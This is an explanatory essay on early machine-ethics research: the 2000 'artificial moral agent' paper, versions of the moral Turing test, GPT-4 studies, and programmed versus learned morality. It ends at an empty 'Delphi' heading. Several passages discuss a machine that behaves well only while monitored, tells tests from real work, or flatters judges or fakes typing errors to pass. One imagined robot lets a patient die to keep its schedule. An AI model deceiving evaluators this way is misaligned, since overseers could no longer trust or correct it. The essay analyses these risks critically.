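# The first research on artificial moral agents: Allen, Varner and Zinser and the work that followed, 2000 to 2005

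## What problem did the 2000 paper set out to solve?

Machine ethics is research on building moral decision-making into machines. It differs from the older subject of computer ethics, which concerns what people do with computers. Researchers in machine ethics hope to build an artificial moral agent, or AMA, which is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do, whether or not it is conscious or responsible for the result. The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser introduced the term in 2000 in "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", an article in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The title plays on Immanuel Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*. Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted to know how to build a machine that acts morally and how to tell whether the attempt had worked.

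The article came about more or less by chance. Allen taught at Texas A&M University, and his publications from the 1990s deal largely with animal play, communication and cognition. He had also taken postgraduate courses in AI and written software for teaching logic. In the 2022 Carnegie Council podcast *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, he recalled that the logic software led the journal to ask him for an article on anything he liked. While looking for a subject, he came across a remark by one of AI's pioneers that the field needed philosophers to explain how to build machines that act ethically. In a 2010 interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, he described the source as a list of topics on which philosophers could help. He can no longer find it, and remembers only that the author was somebody like Marvin Minsky or John McCarthy. He found little earlier work, which led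 to a title he now calls pretentious. He also found that he didn't know enough about ethics, so he brought in Varner, a colleague who was an ethicist.

### What existed before

The best-known earlier proposal was the three laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in 1942: a robot must not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov based his plots on the ways these laws go wrong. Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre, who later wrote a book with Allen, lists some of them in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007): the laws conflict, two people give competing orders, or the robot knows too little about human motives to apply a law sensibly. The science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop called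 for actual research in "A Question of Responsibility" (AI Magazine, *Vol. 8 No. 1*, 1987). He argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers mean them to, and that the field therefore needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He thought that a program with a hierarchy of goals might be able to hold ethical concepts, but that the hard part would be stating those concepts precisely.

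Four years later the computer scientist James Gips took up the question at a workshop. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) dismissed Asimov's rules as "laws for slaves" and considered what a program would need in order to follow each of the main families of moral theory. Gips built no such program, but the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson built simulated robots. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson entered moral and amoral robots in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. The moral robots did better, which gives some support to Danielson's view that a rational agent can have reason to accept moral constraints. The result is weaker evidence about how to make a machine good, since doing well in such a game means collecting a high payoff for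 oneself.

Others had asked which moral theory a program could follow before Allen, Varner and Zinser did. Wallach credits the three with coining the term "artificial moral agents", for future systems "sensitive to moral considerations in the execution of their tasks, goals, and duties". Under that definition, a machine qualifies by how it does its work, so the term can be applied without first settling whether the machine has a mind. They also looked for a measure of success. Gips had gone no further than asking whether a robot that behaves ethically would really be ethical, and Danielson had measured success by winning. In the 2000 paper they considered a moral Turing test, in which human judges try to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's.

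### One case, three kinds of moral theory

Suppose a hospital robot is carrying the last dose of a drug, and two patients need it. The first has waited since morning, and a nurse has promised her the dose. The second has just arrived and would gain more from it.

Under utilitarianism the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected. Gips worked out what a robot would need in order to reason this way: a description of the situation, a list of possible actions, a means of predicting the outcome of each action, and a way of scoring the outcomes. The score is a weighted sum,

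Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is how well person i fares and wᵢ is how much that person counts. A classical utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. If the dose is worth 2 to the first patient and 5 to the second, the second patient gets it, and the promise matters only through its effects, such as the first patient's distress or a loss of trust in the hospital. But utilitarianism can be hard on an unlucky few, and Gips mentions a common repair, which is to give more weight to people who are already badly off. If the first patient's life has gone so badly that she gets a weight of 3, the totals become 6 and 5, and the robot turns round. Someone has to choose the weights before the robot can do any arithmetic, and that choice is already a moral one.

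Deontology is the view that duty requires or forbids some acts whatever their consequences. Kant's ethics is the main example. His test is to act only on a principle that you could at the same time will to be a universal law. Making a promise you intend to break fails the test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe a promise. A robot that reasoned this way would lean towards the first patient. Gips thought Kant's test would be tough to program and had more hope for explicit lists of rules, such as the ten proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, which include "Keep your promise" and "Don't cause pain". But those two rules conflict if withholding the drug from the second patient counts as causing pain. The usual answer is to treat each rule as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. The robot then needs a way to tell which duty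 is weightier, and Gips had no ready method for that.

In virtue ethics, morality is first a matter of good character. The question becomes what a just and kind nurse would do, and no formula gives the answer. Aristotle held that people acquire good character by practice, becoming just by doing just acts. Gips saw a likeness between this and connectionist AI, in which networks learn from examples instead of following stated rules. A hospital robot might learn from many nurses' decisions, so the choice of nurses would matter a good deal.

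### The argument

Allen, Varner and Zinser started from the concern that a machine that can do useful things on its own can also do harmful ones. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, later explained why designers can't just foresee the harm and prevent it. Hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, contribute parts to one machine, and it may be that no one person understands how the whole will respond to a new situation. One of their everyday examples is a search engine that may collect legally private data without the user knowing. In another, a credit card company's computer blocked Allen's card after he drove from Texas to California without leaving a trail of purchases, and he had to phone a person to get it unblocked. That was only a nuisance, but the same kind of decision by an automated medical system could deny someone an operation.

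Machines can do harm, so it seems natural to give them a moral standard, but ethicists disagree about which standard is right, as the hospital case illustrates, and about what makes something a moral agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered Deep Blue, the chess machine that played Garry Kasparov, in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay named after the homicidal computer in the film *2001*. A human grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life, and might deserve blame for failing to. Deep Blue could not consider such possibilities, so Dennett thought it fell short of full moral responsibility, though he went on to imagine a version that could consider more than chess. Himma used different criteria in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. On Himma's account, dogs and people both perform acts and trees do not, but only people deliberate on reasons,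 and a moral agent is one that is accountable for what it does. Allen told the Carnegie Council that philosophers in Kant's tradition disliked his calling machines "autonomous", because to them autonomy means the reflective freedom to act on one's own reasons. He meant only that the machine acts without a person checking every decision.

The disagreement over moral theory may matter less in practice than it first appears. By 2010 Allen was stressing how much people agree on. A utilitarian, a Kantian, a Christian and a Buddhist, for example, will all condemn stabbing the stranger in the next seat on a train. Most machines that were making harmful decisions at the time could not take harm into account at all, so almost any sensible moral theory would have improved them. This is a good reply for crude machines, but it doesn't help the robot with the last dose, because everyone already agrees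 that both patients matter.

A designer who tries to bypass the theorists by copying human conduct risks copying wrongdoing too, and people may not accept from a machine what they tolerate from each other. Gips had already remarked that few human beings live flawlessly as moral saints, "But a robot could." Wallach gives a reason to expect more of machines: they have no emotions or selfish drives except those their builders put in, and they could in principle examine more options than a person can. The point about emotions and drives applies best to a machine whose goals somebody wrote by hand, since one that learns from human examples may also pick up human faults.

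At the other extreme, moral perfection may be impossible to compute. As Allen put it in 2010, there is not enough time in the world to work out all the consequences of an action, even with perfect information. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore saw the designer as having to aim somewhere between ordinary human behaviour and perfection, with no agreed theory for deciding where.

The argument shows only that if machines are going to act unsupervised, they should be able to take harm into account. Someone could accept every step and still conclude that people should supervise the machines rather than build artificial moral agents (AMAs). Allen and colleagues partly conceded this in 2006, when they wrote that if AMAs turned out to have clear limits, people should intervene more in the machines' decisions. Yet the same article called the design of AMAs "necessary and inevitable", which is hard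 to reconcile with leaving supervision open as an alternative.

### Acting as if, and who answers for the harm

Disagreement over what a moral agent is could have stopped the project before it started, but the question could be set aside. An engineer needs a machine that behaves as a moral agent would, and whether it really is one can be settled later. In 2006 Allen and colleagues described the task as finding "ways of getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents", and admitted that they disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. They compared such a machine with a toaster. Nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, and a machine that harms someone out of ignorance may be just as blameless, but protecting people from injury requires a machine that can recognise a possible harm and choose accordingly. The robot in the hospital has to recognise that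 one patient has been made a promise and that the other would benefit more, and whether it feels anything about them makes no difference to who gets the dose.

This seems right for behaviour, but not for blame. After an accident somebody has to answer for it, and a machine that only acts as if it were a moral agent cannot. Some critics therefore objected that researchers who call machines "agents" help people disown responsibility for the consequences of their own technology.

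Allen took the objection seriously in the 2010 interview, but thought the phrase might have the opposite effect. Artificial sweeteners are not sugar, and "artificial" in front of "moral agent" reminds people that they shaped the thing themselves. The combination creates what he called "a kind of dissonance", which might make users wary of overestimating the machine.

He offered this as likely but gave no evidence, and some of his own remarks count against it. In the same interview he warned that when a robot answers a sad face with a sad face, people may credit it with more empathy than it has. In the Carnegie Council podcast he told of a friend who believed that a program for recognising drawings was improving as she used it. In fact the program was not learning, and she had learned to draw the kind of picture it could recognise. If people misread machines this easily, a slightly jarring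 term is unlikely to put them on guard. The name may not be the main danger either. Wallach describes how a doctor might hesitate to overrule an ethically sensitive program, knowing that a lawyer could later go through the computer's records. Whatever it was called, a program meant only to advise could end up in effect making the decisions.

Deborah Johnson asked Allen and Wallach why they concentrated on machine autonomy at all. Since people usually set the agenda and give machines their roles, she asked, why not design the whole arrangement of people and machines to reach acceptable decisions? In the hospital example, her question becomes why the robot is choosing between the two patients and who arranged for it to do so. Allen told the Carnegie Council that he and Wallach took this more seriously than the other criticisms, and that their 2009 book, *Moral Machines*, had not really dealt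 with it. He only partly agrees with Johnson. He still thinks better machines are a large part of what people need, because so many machines already act with nobody watching each decision.

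## Can a moral Turing test show that a machine acts morally?

Building better machines requires a way to tell when one is better, which is easy for many machines. Allen and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a good chess computer wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision, but that good conduct is much harder to specify. For example, people may disagree about whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if that delays a job for its owner. They will then also disagree about whether the robot is working properly.

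In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden person and a hidden computer. The computer does well if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser hoped that a similar game would avoid disagreements about ethics, since judges can compare a machine with a person without first deciding whether Kant or the utilitarians are right.

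### Three versions of the test

The simplest moral Turing test (MTT) in the 2000 paper restricts Turing's game to conversation about morality. Judges might ask both players who should get the last dose of the drug, and why. If they can't identify the machine more often than they would by guessing, it counts as a moral agent. But talking well about morality is different from acting well. A machine could say admirable things about promises and then take the dose to the wrong patient, and a decent nurse might be very bad at explaining herself.

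Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a version of the moral Turing test that compares actions. Judges read pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, without any details that would identify the agents. The machine fails if the judges pick it out more often than chance. Eloquence no longer helps the machine, but it could fail because it consistently behaves better than a person would.

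The comparative moral Turing test (cMTT) deals with this by having judges say whether one of the two agents acted less morally than the other, rather than guess which is the machine. The machine passes unless the judges find it the less moral one.

In an invented example, judges read 100 pairs of descriptions, each about a hospital robot and a nurse in similar situations. The robot always reports its own mistakes, and the nurses usually do. Some judges notice that one agent is suspiciously honest, and they correctly pick out the robot in 60 of the 100 pairs. Guessing would give 60 or more correct answers only about 3 times in 100, so the robot fails the version that asks judges to identify it. A new group of judges then reads the same pairs and says who acted less morally. They name the nurse in 45 pairs, the robot in 25 and neither in 30, so the robot passes the cMTT with the same conduct.

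Suppose that 22 of the robot's 25 bad marks are for trifles, such as waking a patient too early, but that in the other 3 cases it ignored a patient's call for help in order to stay on schedule, and the patient died. The nurses' 45 bad marks are all for trifles. The robot still passes, because the tally counts each pair once, however serious the wrong. If a death counts as much as 50 trifles, the robot's total is 22 + 150 = 172 against the nurses' 45, and it fails. But somebody has to choose that number, like the weights in Gips's sum, and the test was meant to avoid settling such questions in advance. A stricter rule could fail the machine if judges find it worse in even one pair. That rule would fail this robot without any weights, but it would also fail a robot whose only wrong was once waking a patient too early, and probably every nurse as well.

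### Is the human standard too low?

A machine passes the cMTT if it does no worse than the people it is compared with, which may be a low standard. If the nurses in the example routinely hide their mistakes, a robot that hides its own slightly less often will pass.

An obvious reply is that testers could compare the robot with better people, such as nurses whose colleagues trust their judgement. Choosing those nurses would bring some moral judgement back into the test, but this is probably acceptable, because people agree more readily about who is a good nurse than about which moral theory is true.

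Choosing better people for the comparison doesn't improve the judges, though. A machine could lose marks for a correct but unpopular opinion, or for pointing out a bad consequence that people prefer to ignore. The cMTT measures how moral a machine seems to a particular group of judges, so a machine may do better by flattering their prejudices.

### Could a skilled deceiver pass?

A psychopath might easily discuss right and wrong, and so might a machine that had learned what people like to hear. Judging actions instead of conversation makes deception harder, because the machine then has to behave well. But a deceiver can also behave well while someone is monitoring it.

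How much this matters depends on what passing the test is meant to prove. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* sets out three readings of Turing's original game, and each has a counterpart for morality. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. By the same reasoning, a deceiver who never misbehaves is as moral as anyone. Many people would find that hard to accept, though an engineer who only wants the patients to be safe might not mind. On the inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine imitates, or even duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. For morality, success would be evidence about what the machine will do later, but weak evidence if the machine can distinguish a test from ordinary work. On the third reading, a machine thinks if the people in the game respond to it as a thinking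 thing.

The inductive reading seems the most useful for a hospital deciding whether to buy the robot. Even an honest machine can pass the test and do harm later. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test*, lists software errors among the test's limitations, along with imitation and the machine's lack of understanding.

The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn is more optimistic. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends the test as a "good sufficiency test" for an artificial intelligence acting morally. Passing a sufficiency test is enough to show that the machine acts morally, but failing doesn't show that it acts immorally. This answers the objection that a robot could fail because judges recognize it by its honesty, but not the objection that a deceptive machine could pass.

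Diane Proudfoot responded later in 2024 with a critique, *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn (2025) replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*. Proudfoot had argued in earlier work that Turing's game depends on people's reactions, citing his remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept". If this is what Turing had in mind, a defender of the moral version can't appeal to him for the idea that the right behaviour is enough. A moral test that followed Turing closely would also make a machine's morality depend partly on how its judges respond to it. This is awkward because most people think cruelty would still be wrong even if every judge approved of it.

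Bohn's claim that passing is sufficient looks strongest when the machine has a long record of behaviour that includes occasions when it could have gained by behaving badly and had no reason to think anyone would find out. A short conversation supports the claim much less.

### Does the test hide the reasoning?

The robot might give the dose to the first patient because it took the nurse's promise into account, or because that patient's bed was nearer. A judge who reads only what the robot did can't tell which reason it acted on, but a robot that goes by distance will choose the wrong patient if someone moves the other bed closer.

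Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, call the moral Turing test (MTT) insufficient for evaluating an autonomous system and propose verification as a better standard. Verification requires a transparent system that explicitly represents how it makes decisions based on norms. An inspector could then check whether a promise figured in the robot's decision instead of guessing from the outcome. Testing more kinds of behaviour may not be an adequate substitute. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) mentions an argument that even a "Total MTT", covering the full range of moral behaviour as well as conversation, would not be a workable ethical criterion. The paper also treats the MTT as an early test of what people now call value alignment, because moral behaviour is one part of behaviour in general.

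Verification tells the two robots apart better than the MTT does. But somebody has to state the norms before an inspector can check them, so the disagreement that Allen, Varner and Zinser hoped to bypass returns at the design stage. Verification is also better suited to machines whose rules a programmer wrote down. A language model learns to produce text from a very large body of human writing and has no readable list of norms inside it, so its testers have to rely much more on its behaviour, despite the faults of behavioural tests.

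Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, complain instead that the versions of the MTT focus on conversation and not on morally significant actions. This is unfair to the 2000 paper, where Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed comparing real actions for that reason, but it is a fair description of the experiments that researchers have since run on language models.

### GPT-4 takes the test

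Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both the MTT and the cMTT on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. As far as they knew, nobody had systematically tested either one before.

The researchers used ten short scenarios in which somebody breaks a rule. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers kept the most highly rated answers. They took GPT-4's first answer to each scenario. Its original answers were much longer than the students', so the researchers set a limit of 600 characters. GPT-4's answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. The researchers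 also cut phrases like "In my opinion", because almost all of GPT-4's answers began that way.

Of the 299 US adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks and were included in the analysis. They first saw the answers in pairs, one from a student and one from GPT-4, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They compared each pair on ten measures, such as which answer they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous. GPT-4 was rated higher on seven, including virtue, intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. The answers did not reliably differ in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed. Only seven participants suspected that the author of some answers was not human. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 met the standard for passing the cMTT.

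GPT-4 led consistently, but mostly not by much. On each measure, a participant's score could range from 10 in the students' favour to 10 in GPT-4's. The median lead was 3 points for intelligence and 1 point for virtue, so a typical participant preferred GPT-4 on virtue in about one more pair than they preferred the student.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Participants were right about 71% of the time on average across the ten pairs, and 80% of them were right on more than half of the pairs. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a case about someone who set a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. Much like the invented hospital robot, GPT-4 therefore passed the comparison but failed the identification test.

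It is less clear how participants recognised the computer's answers. 70% of them selected word choice from a list of possible differences, and 70% selected length. In their own comments, 68% noted at least once that the computer's answer was more rational or less emotional. Participants gave all these explanations after the researchers had revealed that a computer was involved, so they may have been rationalising their guesses.

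Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's answers may have helped participants identify them as machine-written. One of their results counts somewhat against this. Participants preferred GPT-4 more strongly on moral transgressions than on breaches of convention, but they were slightly better at identifying it on breaches of convention. If quality had been the main clue, the opposite pattern would be more likely. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a 2025 reply in *Scientific Reports*, attributes the high ratings to style, as its title indicates. If that is correct, the same polished prose may have both raised GPT-4's ratings and made it easier to identify, and the ratings are weaker evidence of good moral judgement.

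The study tested GPT-4's written judgements, not its actions. GPT-4 explained why other people's conduct was wrong, but had no opportunity to help or harm anyone. Participants couldn't ask it follow-up questions, as a judge in Turing's game could. Explaining what is wrong with armed robbery is also not very hard. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that criminal psychopaths can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention too, and they think GPT-4 also resembles psychopaths in getting high marks for rationality but not for compassion.

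### Later tests of moral competence

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, ran experiments with 230 participants and harder cases. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two models that predate GPT-4, davinci-002 and davinci-003. The scenarios included the "footbridge" dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Each answer had a yes-or-no verdict and a written justification. New participants then guessed whether a person or a machine had written each answer, with a 5-cent bonus for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it.

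Participants identified the source 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with the more advanced davinci-003. As with GPT-4, the more capable model was no harder to identify. In dilemmas like the footbridge case, participants agreed more with davinci-003 than with the human answers. But across the experiments as a whole, they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not they were right about the source.

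This is a serious problem for the cMTT. Judges who think they have spotted the machine may mark it down for that reason, so the comparison only works if they don't suspect that a machine is involved. Aharoni and colleagues prevented suspicion by not mentioning computers until the ratings were finished. That would probably be harder now that so many people use chatbots and know how they write. Garcia and colleagues also found that length, typing errors and first-person pronouns affected whether people thought an answer came from a human or a machine. If typing errors make an answer look human, a machine might get more agreement just by making a few.

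A model's moral verdicts may also be too unstable to judge. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions could change when the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A person whose answer changed for that reason would not be thought to have a considered view. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold up. A single answer per scenario, which is what Aharoni and colleagues took from GPT-4, is therefore weak evidence of the answer a model would give next time. Oh and Demberg recommend using several wordings and several samples. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a tester would have to check.

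Oh and Demberg tested verdicts, while Garcia and colleagues tested verdicts together with written reasons. Written reasons may differ from a model's actual reasoning, because a model can produce a good justification for an answer it reached in some other way. Neither group tested conduct. To test it, researchers would need to return to the paired actions of the 2000 paper and compare records of what a model did, for example while managing a ward's drug supplies, with records of what people did in the same position. They would also need a great many records, because if a machine commits a grave wrong once in every thousand acts, a random sample of 100 acts will contain no grave wrong about nine times out of ten.

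## Should moral behaviour be programmed, learned or both?

Allen recalled in 2010 that he began the 2000 paper by asking whether a computer could carry out a moral theory such as Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. He and his co-authors found serious difficulties with this. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) sorted the possible methods of building moral machines into three kinds in *Artificial Morality: Top-down, Bottom-up, and Hybrid Approaches*, which shares only its main title with Danielson's book. In a top-down approach, programmers build a stated moral theory or set of rules into the machine, which then applies it to cases. In a bottom-up approach, moral behaviour arises from learning, development or simulated evolution, without a stated theory. A hybrid approach combines stated principles with learned behaviour.

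The three also wrote a companion paper on the first two approaches. In it, they acknowledged that the builders of a bottom-up system may have a definite standard in mind, and may even take it from a moral theory. For example, an engineer could reward a learning robot according to how much good it does, without giving it a utilitarian rule to apply.

### Can a computer apply a moral theory?

The main attraction of the top-down approach is that anyone can read the rules. Allen points out that they make the machine's ethical commitments explicit and can be used to explain a decision afterwards. In the 2000 paper, Allen, Varner and Zinser thought this approach safer than some others because it promises "an idealistic standard to govern the actions of AMAs". But the machine must be able to work out what the standard requires.

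For a utilitarian robot, this means predicting consequences. Suppose that giving the last dose to the second patient could turn out in ten ways, each of which could lead to ten further developments, and so on. After six steps, the robot has a million branches to score for a single act, which takes about 17 minutes at a thousand branches a second. Looking three steps further ahead means a billion branches and more than eleven days. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. The designer has to stop the calculation somewhere, but under utilitarianism every consequence counts, however remote.

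The philosopher Jakob Stenseke has since studied such problems using computational complexity theory, which describes how the work a problem requires grows with its size. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) first assumes an imaginary oracle that reports the exact value of any outcome, so the machine doesn't have to predict anything. Choosing the best of n single acts then takes about n checks. But acts can interact, as when two drugs that are harmless alone make a dangerous mixture, so the machine has to check all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. If the order matters too, the number grows faster still. Four possible acts give 15 combinations or 64 ordered plans, and ten give 1,023 combinations or 9,864,100 ordered plans. With twenty acts, a computer that checked a billion ordered plans a second would need about 210 years to check them all.

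Real machines have no oracle, so they also have to work out what causes what. One standard tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, with a probability attached to each link. Stenseke cites proofs that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Even approximating them is NP-hard in general. The calculation is easy for some simple networks, such as a chain of causes, so a designer can keep the network simple, at the risk of leaving out a cause that matters.

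Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". That seems right if "perfect" means always finding the best act in a problem of any size. A robot with four jobs to arrange may still do well, since it can check all 64 plans almost instantly. People can't do the larger calculations either, which led Allen and colleagues to ask in 2006 how a theory that no program can implement could be a sufficient guide for human beings. A common utilitarian reply is that the theory defines the best act, but people come closer to it by following rules of thumb than by calculating. A machine could follow rules of thumb too, but its designers would have to show that the rules usually lead to good results, which would raise some of the same difficulties of prediction.

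Kant's test has a different problem. Suppose the robot is thinking of giving the promised dose to someone else. It first has to state the principle it would be acting on, which might be "break a promise whenever it suits you" or "break a promise when somebody needs the drug much more". The act fits both, and the test may well reject the first and allow the second. The robot then has to work out what would happen if everyone acted on the principle, including whether patients would stop believing nurses. This requires a good model of human psychology and of how a whole society would react.

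Much of the difficulty in programming a machine to follow the Golden Rule is getting the knowledge it needs. Stenseke calculates that checking two possible acts against five preferences for each of 8 billion people takes 80 billion steps. A modern computer can do that, but nobody can supply the list of preferences. A machine could consult only its own preferences instead, but a judge who used the same method would never send a criminal to prison, because the judge wouldn't want to be imprisoned. Stenseke thinks a proper analysis of general rules closer to Kant's would require a computational specification of an adult human being.

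Stated rules work better in a narrow setting. Allen and colleagues compare two constraints, "Obey posted speed limits" and "Never cause harm to a human being". The first is much easier to program. Stenseke remarks that a machine might best follow a rule against harming others by doing nothing. Treating harm as collision covers many cases for a self-driving car, but a robot in a classroom could hurt a child in countless ways that its programmers never listed. Wallach thought that a single theory might be enough within one field, such as a short list of prima facie duties in medicine or utilitarian calculation in finance, but that a machine working in several fields would be much harder to design.

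### Can a machine learn to be moral?

A bottom-up designer might show the robot many past cases, each with a nurse's verdict, and let it find a pattern. Learning theory gives an estimate of how many cases it would need. Suppose that the learner chooses from a fixed list of |H| possible rules, one of which agrees with all the verdicts. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time will survive n random cases with a probability of at most e^(−εn). The chance that any bad rule survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk of failure, δ, gives the formula that Stenseke uses:

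n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe each case, such as whether anyone has made a promise and whether the patient is in pain. The hospital will accept a 5% error rate and a 1% risk that the training fails. If the right rule is a simple list of conditions, in which each fact must be true, must be false or doesn't matter, there are 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion, and around 530 training cases are enough. If the rule could be anything, the formula gives about 14.5 million cases. But 20 yes-or-no facts can describe only about a million different situations, so the robot might as well memorise the right answer for each one.

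So learning is practical only if the designer can assume something about what the right answers look like. That assumption is often reasonable, but the formula also requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. Even then, it guarantees only agreement with the nurses, not that the nurses are right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make a related distinction between "values" as what people happen to prefer and "values" as ethical principles that they can reasonably defend. We learn about the two in different ways, and the paper connects this distinction with the earlier one between bottom-up and top-down methods. A machine that infers preferences from behaviour is learning values in the first sense.

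Another possibility is to have the machine develop morally in stages, as a child does. Wallach suggested drawing on Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, psychologists who described how children's moral reasoning develops, so that a machine could progress from simpler moral problems to harder ones. Engineers might only have to do this once, because they could copy the resulting software, although copying would also reproduce any faults in the machine's upbringing. Allen and colleagues thought that development might be the most feasible route, but they also noted how unreliable it is at producing moral human beings.

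In simulated evolution, programs compete without needing a teacher, the successful ones leave more copies, and small random changes supply new variants. Some theorists think natural selection favoured cooperation and fairness in much the same way, and Danielson used such simulations to study how social values emerge. But the programs evolve towards whatever behaviour earns points, whether or not it is moral.

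Take a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts five rounds. In each round both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. One kind of program, the copier, cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's last move. The other kind always betrays. Their total scores are:

| | Against a copier | Against a betrayer |
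| --- | --- | --- |
| Copier's score | 15 | 4 |
| Betrayer's score | 9 | 5 |

If programs meet at random and 20% of them are copiers, a copier averages 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 points and a betrayer 5.8, so the copiers spread. If only 10% are copiers, the averages are 5.1 and 5.4, and the betrayers take over. In a game of two rounds instead of five, copiers can never do better than betrayers, whatever the mix, even though betrayal is no less wrong in a short game. Even in the longer game, a mutant that copies for four rounds and betrays in the last will score 17 against a copier, while another copier would score 15.

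The designer could choose payoffs under which cooperation always wins, but cooperation isn't always good. If the two players are companies that supply a hospital with drugs, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, evolution under the same payoffs may produce a stable cartel, because the patients who pay for it don't appear in the payoff table. The designer could subtract points for the harm to patients, but would have to decide how many. Wallach admitted that it was unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have, or how anyone could usefully define it.

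### Why combine them?

Programmed rules are easy to inspect but hard to write for every situation, and a machine that follows them may fall into what Allen and Wallach called a "computational black hole", where it can never gather and process all the information a rule requires. A machine that learns can respond quickly to a new situation with limited information, but once it becomes complex enough, the reasons for its actions are often unclear. Allen has said that in 2000 he and his co-authors already discussed combining the two approaches.

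He described the hybrid more fully in the 2010 interview. Training would first give the machine quick and generally sound reactions. A rule like "never borrow a tool without asking" can't do this alone, since borrowing without asking is sometimes acceptable and may even be obligatory. The machine would then review what happened in light of stated principles. If it found that it had harmed somebody or violated a right, it would retrain its reactions or change the principles.

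Suppose the hospital robot has learned from nurses to favour the patient who will benefit most, and gives the dose to the second patient. It later learns about the promise to the first. Using a stated principle about keeping promises, the robot identifies its choice as a possible mistake and adjusts its reactions so that it will check for promises next time. But perhaps the mistake was in the principle, and the nurse should never have made the promise. The hybrid as Allen described it has no procedure for deciding whether to revise the robot's habit or its principle.

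Allen compared this scheme with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for military robots. Arkin's "ethical governor" checks an action just before the robot carries it out, and an "ethical adaptor" updates the robot's constraints if a later review finds a violation. Allen thought his own scheme was closer to the adaptor. The main difference was that Arkin treated rules such as the Geneva Conventions as known and fixed. That makes the engineering easier but suits a well-defined battlefield better than a hospital or home.

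Virtue ethics fits a hybrid approach well because people can describe a virtue in words but have to acquire it by practice. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* develops this idea in the chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009). A designer could write down what honesty involves and use the description to correct a machine that is learning from experience. The designer would not have to reduce honesty to a formula, but would still need a way to tell whether the machine had become honest or had only learned to behave honestly during training.

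Allen, Smit and Wallach stressed that different strategies call for different criteria of success. A natural test for a top-down machine is whether it reaches the verdicts that its theory implies, though a machine with a bad theory could pass. For a bottom-up machine, testers can measure how well it does on cases it hasn't seen, if they already have a standard for scoring it. A hybrid has to do reasonably well on both tests, and its parts also have to work together when they produce conflicting verdicts.

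The 2005 paper discussed strategies but did not specify a working machine. It didn't settle how a program should represent a principle so that it could recognise a violation, or how strongly a violation should change what the machine has learned. Wallach saw integrating the parts as a further problem, and hoped that evolutionary computing might one day help them organise themselves. In 2010, Allen said that getting a machine to re-evaluate itself was perhaps where the project "really does slide down the slope into science fiction".

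### Delphi

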